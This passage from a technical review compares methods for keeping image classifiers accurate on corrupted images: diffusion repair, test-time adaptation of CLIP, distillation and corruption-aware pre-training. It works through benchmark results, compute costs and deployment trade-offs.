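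The 2025 method SteeringTTA keeps DDA's guidance but develops four candidate repairs at once. At intervals, it drops weak candidates and copies strong ones. It first favours candidates that keep the probability on the classes the classifier originally rated plausible, then gradually favours those that produce a single confident prediction. The table gives ResNet-50 results at severity 5.

| Corruption | No repair | DDA | SteeringTTA |
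|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 14.6% | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| Motion blur | 12.8% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Contrast | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Average of 15 | 18.4% | 31.1% | 31.6% |

The half-point lead over DDA is weak evidence of an improvement, because the test used only 500 images per corruption (five sets of 100) and each experiment ran once. The differences between corruptions are much clearer. The three kinds of noise account for about 70% of DDA's total gain over no repair, while results on fog and low contrast get slightly worse with either method.

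The main limit is the set of repairs that the guided diffusion model can produce, not how the program chooses among them. Even when the program picked candidates using the true labels, which are unavailable in practice, average accuracy rose only to 33.5%, and accuracy on fog and contrast was still lower than with no repair.

### Cutting the number of diffusion steps

DDA is slow because it runs a large network on full-size images for about 50 steps. *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee et al., 2024) introduces Decorruptor, which reduces this computation in two stages.

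They started from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that works on a compressed version of the picture. They trained it on pairs of clean and altered ImageNet photographs with the instruction "Clean the image". The resulting model needs 20 steps. They then distilled it into a consistency model, a network that learns to jump to the finished image from any point in the process. If $x_t$ and $x_{t'}$ are noisier and cleaner stages of the same repair, the network $f$ learns to satisfy

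$$
f(x_t, t) = f(x_{t'}, t').
$$

This version needs only four steps. The table gives time per image on one L40 GPU and accuracy with ResNet-50 at severity 5.

| Method | Time per image | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 19.5 s | 29.7% |
| Decorruptor, 20 steps | 0.42 s | 30.5% |
| Decorruptor, 4 steps, one repair | 0.10 s | 27.5% |
| Decorruptor, 4 steps, four repairs averaged | 0.14 s | 32.8% |
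| Decorruptor, 4 steps, eight repairs averaged | 0.25 s | 34.2% |

Processing 10,000 images would take about 54 hours with DDA and 23 minutes with Decorruptor when it averages four repairs per image. A single four-step Decorruptor repair is less accurate than DDA, but different runs make different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them. Decorruptor's lead over DDA shrinks with stronger classifiers. With eight repairs, it is 4.5 points on ResNet-50 but only 0.4 on ConvNeXt-B.

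On the unfamiliar corruptions of ImageNet-C̄, averaging four Decorruptor repairs raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 47.1%, compared with 29.4% for DDA. This gain is much larger than on ImageNet-C, possibly because the alterations used to train Decorruptor, which blend photographs with fractals and other patterns, resemble some of the ImageNet-C̄ corruptions. Oh and colleagues do not report the distance between the two, so the result may overstate how well the method handles new kinds of damage.

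Repair can also be combined with test-time adaptation. Averaging in the predictions for images repaired by the 20-step model raised Tent's accuracy from 43.0% to 45.5%. With DeYO, a stronger adaptation method, the gain was smaller, from 48.6% to 49.5%.

### What carries over to CLIP

Most of these tests use classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. This favours the repair models, which were also trained on ImageNet photographs, because repair moves an image towards the kind of picture the classifier was trained on. CLIP was trained on a much wider range of web images and is often used to recognise things outside ImageNet's classes. A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet may turn a machine part unlike anything in its training data into an object more like those in ImageNet.

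Tsai and colleagues tested a CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder on drawings and altered styles, but not on common corruptions. Stylized-ImageNet consists of photographs that an algorithm has repainted in the style of artworks.

| Test images | No repair | DiffPure | DDA | GDA without the prediction goal | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 72.7% | 71.4% | 70.6% | 73.4% | 76.5% |
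| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.7% | 48.9% | 44.9% | 51.2% | 55.5% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 22.4% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 22.6% | 25.1% |

DDA lowered CLIP's accuracy on all three sets, by almost six points on sketches. GDA raised it on all three, but most of the gain came from the objective that rewards confident, consistent predictions. This objective uses CLIP's own output to change the pixels, so GDA is close to test-time adaptation and can also reinforce a wrong answer. GDA's measure of photographic style also comes from a CLIP ViT-B/16, so the same type of model both guides the repair and classifies the result. Testing with a SigLIP encoder would show whether the gain depends on this overlap, but the study doesn't do this.

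These results can't be used to predict CLIP's accuracy on noisy or blurry images after repair. Severe noise is the most promising case to test, because repair works best on noise and adaptation does poorly there. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the best adapted CLIP model reached only 23% under Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, while DDA raised a ResNet-50 from about 5% to 50% on a small sample. The two encoders differ too much to compare these figures directly.

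### Checks before use

Tests should also run clean images through the repair step, since a deployed system will often receive them. Gao and colleagues report classifier accuracy on original clean images but not on clean images after diffusion. The diffused clean images they show look almost unchanged, but accuracy could still drop. The test should use the encoder's usual resizing and normalisation constants, so that repair is the only difference.

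A gate can limit the damage by sending only degraded images to the repair model. Let $r$ be the share of images that are degraded, $g$ the accuracy gained by repairing them, and $h$ the accuracy lost by repairing clean ones. If the gate catches a share $d$ of degraded images and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean ones, the overall change is

$$
r\,d\,g - (1-r)\,f\,h.
$$

Suppose 10% of images are degraded, and repair raises accuracy by 12 points on degraded images but lowers it by 3 points on clean ones. Repairing every image then lowers overall accuracy by 1.5 points. A gate that sends 80% of degraded images and 10% of clean images to repair ($d = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$) instead raises overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Only 17% of images are repaired, so if each repair takes 140 milliseconds, the average added time is 24 milliseconds per image, plus the time for the gate itself.

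One option is to use CLIP as the gate. *VL-UR* (2025), a restoration system for bad weather, compares each image with texts of the form "The image has (type) degradation" and adjusts the repair to the best match. This is risky with an unmodified CLIP model, because CLIP named corruptions poorly in tests by Adachi and colleagues. *AutoDIR* (2023), another restoration system, fine-tunes CLIP to respond to image quality instead of content, and reports that this detects degradation more accurately than the original CLIP. A gate should also recognise fog and low contrast as separate cases, because diffusion repair tends to make them worse.

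GDA repairs every image but keeps the result only if it lowers the entropy of the classifier's prediction. Gao and colleagues tried the same rule with DDA and found it almost as accurate as averaging. But the rule saves no time, and a low-entropy prediction can still be wrong.

Latency needs measuring on the actual hardware. Gao and colleagues timed DDA at 13.5 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti, while Oh and colleagues measured 19.5 seconds on an L40, a newer and faster GPU, so the software and settings clearly matter. The measurements should cover the whole path from image to answer and include the slowest cases as well as the average, because a gate doesn't shorten the delay for the images that are repaired. They should also include memory. Decorruptor with four repairs used about 7.3 gigabytes together with its classifier, and DDA used 12.7, which could rule out either method on a small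 device attached to a camera.

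## Comparing the methods on equal terms

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, diffusion repair raised a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy by 11.0 points, and Local Margin Restoration raised a CLIP model's accuracy by 11.6. These similar gains don't show that the methods are equally good, because the experiments differ in the starting model, the test images the method could learn from and the computation it used.

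### Why published gains cannot be ranked

Whether a method helps can depend on the starting model. Bao and colleagues used a different encoder for each benchmark, so even Mint's gains on the three benchmarks are not directly comparable. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran more than 20 adaptation methods in one code base, a benchmark they call TTABC. BATCLIP raised the ImageNet-C accuracy of a ViT-B/16 CLIP model from 25.5% to 30.9%, but lowered that of a ResNet-50 CLIP model from 11.3% to 3.2%. This is probably because the ResNet normalises each image with statistics from the whole batch, while the transformer does not.

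Severity matters too, since DDA's gain with a ResNet-50 disappeared at severity 3.

Some methods also use more test data than others. TPT adapts to one image at a time, while *Panda* (2025), a method that uses shuffled image patches to correct biased predictions, adapts on batches of 100. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) scores the model after it has adapted to the entire test set. This adaptation raised the ImageNet-C accuracy of a classifier trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 58% to 68.6%. A system that must classify each image as it arrives might not get the full gain.

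Computation time varies even more. In *Panda*'s timings on CIFAR-10, the existing methods took between 17 seconds and 22 minutes. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) tested methods on a stream of images that keeps arriving while they adapt. If a method is $k$ times slower than the stream, it adapts only to every $k$th batch, and the most recently adapted model labels the rest. The table gives the average error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

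| Method | Error when the stream waits | Error at constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SHOT (an older entropy-based method) | 59.9% | 59.1% |

The order of the three methods reverses, although nothing about the images or the classifier has changed.

Tuning also causes differences. In TTABC, the learning rate alone changed the accuracy of one method, TPS, by 7.1 points on ImageNet-A. Reruns can also reverse a published ranking. Maharana and colleagues reported BATCLIP one point ahead of SAR on ImageNet-C, but in TTABC, SAR is ahead by 0.7 points.

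A new method's lead depends on which methods it is compared with. Huang and colleagues reported that Local Margin Restoration scored 5.35 points higher on ImageNet-C than the next-best method they tested. In TTABC, DeYO, an older method for ordinary classifiers, reached 34.98%, only 1.1 points below Local Margin Restoration's published score. The comparison is rough, since unadapted CLIP scored a point higher in TTABC than in Huang and colleagues' paper, perhaps because the test images or prompts differed.

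### A crossed experiment

A fair comparison would apply every remedy to the same two models, one with ordinary pre-training and one with corruption-aware pre-training. Both models need the same architecture, image-caption pairs and number of training steps. Testing each model with no remedy, after fine-tuning, with test-time adaptation or with preprocessing gives eight combinations. The table shows invented accuracies on corrupted images.

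| Pre-training | No remedy | Fine-tuning | Test-time adaptation | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 36% | 34% | 29% |
| Corruption-aware | 33% | 38% | 44% | 34% |

The interaction is the difference between a remedy's gain on the corruption-aware model and its gain on the ordinary one. With $A_{c,r}$ and $A_{o,r}$ for the two models' accuracies under remedy $r$, and 0 for no remedy,

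$$
I_r = (A_{c,r} - A_{c,0}) - (A_{o,r} - A_{o,0}).
$$

For fine-tuning, $I = 5 - 11 = -6$ points. The two treatments overlap, perhaps because both teach the model to ignore the same noise. For test-time adaptation, $I = 11 - 9 = +2$ points, so each treatment makes the other more useful. For preprocessing, $I = 1 - 4 = -3$ points.

Combining the two treatments can still help when their interaction is negative. Fine-tuning the corruption-aware model gives 38%, more than either treatment alone. But the ordinary model reaches 36% with fine-tuning, so someone who already has that model would gain only two more points by repeating the pre-training.

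Small negative interactions can also arise because the better model has fewer errors left to fix. If a remedy corrects 12% of each model's errors, the ordinary model might gain 9 points and the corruption-aware one 8. The interaction is then −1, even though the remedy works equally well on both. Reporting the share of errors removed as well as the points gained would reveal this.

An interaction combines four accuracies, so it varies more by chance than a single score does. If each accuracy varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as AugMix's did in the earlier example, the interaction has a standard deviation of $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$ points. Averaging three runs reduces this to 0.8, for a 95% margin of about 1.6 points. The hypothetical +2 interaction would therefore be weak evidence. Applying all four treatments to the same pre-trained models should help,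 because some of the variation then cancels.

The experiment needs only six pre-training runs, three for each kind, because the remedies reuse the finished models. At the small scale described earlier, they would take about six days on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Several other conditions have to be the same or explicit:

- Fine-tuning should use the same corruptions as the corruption-aware pre-training, plus a control run on clean images. If the test is zero-shot accuracy, it should use captions or distillation instead of class labels.
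- Test-time adaptation should see each image once, in the same order for both models, with separate results for single images and batches.
- The researchers should choose all settings on separate corruptions and then fix them. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends the four development corruptions of ImageNet-C for this, and warns that well-tuned simple baselines can match sophisticated methods.
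- Each result should come with its total computation, before and during use.

The researchers should calculate the interaction separately for each corruption family and for the held-out corruptions.

### The closest existing comparison

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, ran part of such an experiment. Their benchmark, TTA-VLM, covers 15 test-time adaptation methods (eight episodic and seven online) on 15 datasets. The methods start from CLIP, from SigLIP and from three kinds of CLIP model that other researchers had already tuned:

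- CoOp learns the vectors of the text prompt from 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class.
- MaPLe uses the same amount of data but learns prompts for both encoders.
- TeCoA trains the image encoder against adversarial changes to ImageNet photographs.

On untuned CLIP, newer methods improved little on TPT, the oldest. With a ViT-B/16, TPT raised average accuracy on ImageNet and four natural variants from 59.1% to 62.4%, and the best method reached 64.0%. On ten specialised datasets, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images, TPT raised average accuracy from 63.7% to 64.9%, while the online method ECALP did clearly better, at 68.0%. The benchmark's conclusion that progress has been limited therefore applies more to the episodic methods than to the online ones.

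The gains transferred unevenly to SigLIP. Of the seven episodic methods in the main comparison, only TPT improved accuracy on the specialised datasets, from 73.9% to 74.1%. On ImageNet and its variants, the best method gained 4.5 points.

The next table shows average accuracy on the ten specialised datasets for untuned and tuned models, and how much an episodic method (TPT) and an online method (ECALP) each change it.

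| Starting model | Before adaptation | Change with TPT | Change with ECALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 55.8% | +2.0 | +3.5 |
| CoOp, ResNet-50 | 56.2% | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| TeCoA, ResNet-50 | 36.2% | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 63.7% | +1.1 | +4.2 |
| MaPLe, ViT-B/16 | 64.6% | +0.7 | +3.2 |

Most of the interactions are negative. CoOp's is −1.0 points with TPT and −1.3 with ECALP. After ECALP, the small advantage from tuning disappears, and the untuned CLIP models score slightly higher than the CoOp and MaPLe ones. Sheng and colleagues suggest that CoOp has already corrected the decision boundaries that adaptation would otherwise improve.

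Adaptation generally combines poorly with tuning, but TeCoA is an exception. Its interaction is −2.2 with TPT but +1.4 with ECALP. TeCoA starts almost 20 points lower than CLIP, so ECALP has many more errors to correct. Another online method, DPE, cut TeCoA's accuracy in half, to 18.2%. The choice of adaptation method therefore matters at least as much as whether the model is tuned.

Adaptation also made the models' confidence less reliable. For a ResNet-50 CLIP model on ImageNet and its variants, every method compared raised the average expected calibration error, which went from 6.1% to 16.4% with TPT and to 53.0% with ECALP. A new temperature could remove some of this error, but choosing it would require labelled images.

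Sheng and colleagues then removed half of the classes from each list and measured how well confidence separated images of the remaining classes from images of the removed ones. They used the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is random guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Plain CLIP scored 66.2%, and the episodic methods between 62.1% and 65.6%. Mixing images of the removed classes into the stream lowered the online methods' accuracy on the remaining classes by up to 2.1 points.

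None of the 15 datasets contains common corruptions. Five are ImageNet and its natural variants, and the other ten are ordinary images of particular subjects. TTA-VLM is therefore evidence about adaptation on clean images and natural variation. It can't establish that adaptation combines poorly with corruption-aware training, because none of its starting models had that training. TeCoA comes closest, but it was trained on adversarially altered images, and the benchmark did not test it on noise, blur or fog.

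### What changes on corrupted images

TTABC does include ImageNet-C, where the methods rank very differently. The table shows changes in accuracy for a ViT-B/16, averaged over four natural variants of ImageNet and over the 15 corruptions at severity 5.

| Method | What it changes | Natural variants | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPS | Text embeddings | +5.8 | +1.9 |
| DoTA | Stored class statistics | +5.3 | +0.3 |
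| ECALP | Labels shared between images | +3.0 | +4.3 |
| TPT | Text prompt | +2.7 | +0.0 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | +0.7 | +9.5 |
| SAR | Normalisation layers | +0.3 | +6.1 |
| BATCLIP | Normalisation layers in both encoders | +0.3 | +5.4 |

The methods that help most with natural changes do little for corruption, and vice versa. Huang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation layers, which can rescale the internal values that noise and blur distort. TTA-VLM tested none of the three normalisation methods in the table, so its conclusion that gains are small does not apply to them.

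TTABC also contains a small comparison on ImageNet-C that tests TPT on CLIP with and without CoOp. With a ViT-B/16, TPT added 0.04 points to plain CLIP and 0.59 to the CoOp version, an interaction of +0.55. With a ResNet-50, it added 0.40 and 0.29, an interaction of −0.11. Both interactions are too small to mean much, especially since every experiment used a single random seed.

Averaging over all 15 corruptions nearly hides a larger effect under noise. On the three kinds of noise, TPT lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 4.2 points but that of CoOp by only 0.6. On the other 12 corruptions, it raised accuracy by 1.1 points for CLIP and 0.9 for CoOp. CoOp's better prompt therefore seems to prevent most of the harm that TPT does under noise, rather than adding to its benefit elsewhere.

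CoOp learned from clean photographs, so this comparison doesn't cover corruption-aware training either. Adaptation can still help after such training, since the classifier trained with DeepAugment and AugMix gained more than ten points from it. Calculating how the training and adaptation interact would also require the gain from adapting the same classifier trained without the augmentation.

### Cost in encoder passes

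The compute used for training before deployment doesn't depend on how many images the model later processes, while test-time methods use extra compute on every image. The encoder forward pass, which turns one image into one embedding, is a convenient unit for comparing them.

Suppose a user distils a CLIP model on 1 million images for ten epochs. In each epoch, an image takes one pass through the teacher, one through the student, and a backward pass through the student that costs about as much as two forward ones. The total is

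$$
1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 4 = 40 \text{ million passes}.
$$

If test-time adaptation adds $k$ passes per image, its extra compute reaches the same total after $40{,}000{,}000/k$ images. One update needs a backward pass, which counts as two passes, so $k = 2$ and the totals are equal after 20 million images. Alfarra and colleagues found Tent three times as slow as plain inference, which matches $k = 2$.

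For diffusion repair, we assume that each diffusion step takes as much compute as ten encoder passes and that the system classifies both the original and the repaired image. Fifty steps then add $50 \times 10 + 1 = 501$ passes per image. The table also includes a four-step repair model and TPT, which encodes 63 extra views of each image. It leaves out smaller computations, such as TPT's updates to the text prompt.

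| Method | Extra passes per image | Images until the extra cost equals distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time adaptation, one update | 2 | 20 million |
| Diffusion repair, 4 steps | 41 | 976,000 |
| TPT | 63 | 635,000 |
| Diffusion repair, 50 steps | 501 | 80,000 |

A camera that classifies one image per second would reach 80,000 images in 22 hours and 20 million in 231 days. At one image per minute, it would take 55 days to reach 80,000 and 38 years to reach 20 million. Distillation therefore uses less total compute for a busy system, while adaptation may use less for one that handles a few thousand images a day.

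The diffusion figure is plausible but depends heavily on the models. Alfarra and colleagues found that DDA took 810 times as much computation as plain inference with a ResNet-50, which would lower the total to about 49,000 images. A ViT-B/16 takes more computation per pass than a ResNet-50, so the same repair would be a smaller multiple of its inference computation. If a gate sent only a tenth of the images to repair, the same budget would cover ten times as many images, ignoring the computation used by the gate.

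The number of forward passes doesn't measure memory use or running time. In TTA-VLM's measurements on 1,000 images, TPT took 442 seconds and used 14.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 71 seconds and 1.4 gigabytes for plain CLIP. ECALP took 78 seconds and used the same amount of memory as plain CLIP.

Delay can cancel out a gain in accuracy. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine adaptation methods on ImageNet-C, mainly with a ResNet-50, under deadlines, penalties for slow answers and fixed computing budgets. The method that usually won without time limits lost in 211 of 240 timed tests.

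For a hard deadline, they count an image that the system skips as an error. If the system answers a fraction $\alpha$ of the images with accuracy $a$, its useful accuracy is $\alpha a$. It beats an unadapted model with accuracy $a_0$ only if

$$
a > \frac{a_0}{\alpha}.
$$

If images arrive as fast as plain CLIP can process them and adaptation triples the processing time, the adapted system classifies only about a third of the images. A CLIP model with 24.5% accuracy would then need 73.5% accuracy on those images to get as many right as it did without adaptation, far above any result for adaptation on ImageNet-C described here. The problem disappears if faster hardware or a slower stream lets the adapted system keep up, because $\alpha$ then returns to 1.

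### Which method suits which situation

The table compares the methods for a user who starts from a CLIP-style model. The costs come from the example above.

| Method | Data needed | Must know the corruption? | One-off cost | Extra cost per image | Effect on clean accuracy | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption-aware pre-training | All the image-caption pairs | Roughly | A full pre-training run | None | Not established for CLIP; small in DINOv2 tests | Gains may cover only similar corruptions |
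| Fine-tuning with labels | Labelled images from the task | Yes | Low to moderate | None | Often higher on the task, lower elsewhere | The model loses accuracy outside the task |
| Distillation | Unlabelled clean images to corrupt | Yes | 40 million passes | None | Needs testing; clean images in training should protect it | A specialist meets the wrong corruption |
| Online adaptation | A stream of test images | No | None | About 2 passes | Slight gain with BATCLIP on a ViT-B/16, large loss on a ResNet-50 | Errors accumulate, especially with uneven classes |
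| Episodic adaptation (TPT) | One test image | No | None | 63 passes | About 2 points higher on ImageNet | Almost no gain on corruption, and a loss under noise |
| Diffusion repair | A trained repair model | No, but works best on noise | None with a released model | About 40 to 500 passes | Not established for CLIP | Invents detail and can worsen fog |

When a fixed camera has a known blur, the first step is to refocus or replace the lens if possible, since that restores detail no model can recover. If the blur has to stay, distillation is the best fit. The operator can measure the blur by photographing a small point of light, apply it to sharp photographs of similar scenes, and distil the model on the resulting pairs of sharp and blurred images.

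The training set should include some sharp images and several strengths of blur, because focus can change with temperature or distance. A few hundred labelled photographs from the camera can then show whether the student beats the original model. A frozen student's predictions also don't depend on the batch size or the mix of classes that arrives later, as they can when a model adapts during use. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) makes the same point about its own method, which adapts a model to a few images before deployment.

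Online adaptation is a reasonable alternative if the camera takes few pictures or its blur changes unpredictably, provided the classes are not too imbalanced.

Online adaptation is risky for a public service that receives single, mixed images, because one user's image can change the answer to another's. One user may send a noisy photograph of a cat and the next a foggy street. Grouping the requests into small batches doesn't solve this. With batches of eight, *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* found Tent less accurate than the unadapted model on a test of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

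Episodic adaptation prevents one user's images from affecting another's results only because it resets after each image. When Huang, Chen and colleagues ran TPT without resets, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images. Even with resets, TPT's tiny gain on ImageNet-C would not justify 63 extra passes per image.

The service should instead start with the most robust encoder it can run, chosen on a sample of its users' own images. If that isn't accurate enough, the next option is to use a general student distilled on a mix of corrupted and clean images, since the student adds no delay. Repair makes sense only for images that a gate identifies as noisy, and only after tests show that it helps this encoder. Users will also send images of things outside the class list, so the service needs a confidence threshold below which it declines to answer. It should set that threshold using both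 corrupted and clean images.

Corruption-aware training adds much less compute for a laboratory that is going to pre-train anyway. Suppose the run processes 10 billion image-caption samples at three image-encoder passes each, or 30 billion passes in total. Corrupting some of those images adds no encoder passes, only the time it takes to alter the pixels. Adding matched corrupted copies of one-sixteenth of the images would take about 1.9 billion more passes, which is a 6% increase but still 47 times the compute used in the distillation example.

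The laboratory should therefore run the crossed experiment at a small scale first. If the ordinary model does as well as the corruption-aware one after brief distillation on corrupted images, the large run can keep its usual recipe, and each user can distil for the corruptions they care about. If the corruption-aware model still does better after both are distilled, replacing some clean images with corrupted ones is the version that takes the least compute to scale up. Matched copies would have to beat that version by enough to justify the additional passes.

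A loss in accuracy on clean images or in matching detailed captions would be a reason to reduce the share of corrupted images, because every later user of the model would inherit that loss. The laboratory should also save a checkpoint before introducing the corruptions. If they do harm at full scale, it can resume from that checkpoint with clean images instead of repeating the whole run.
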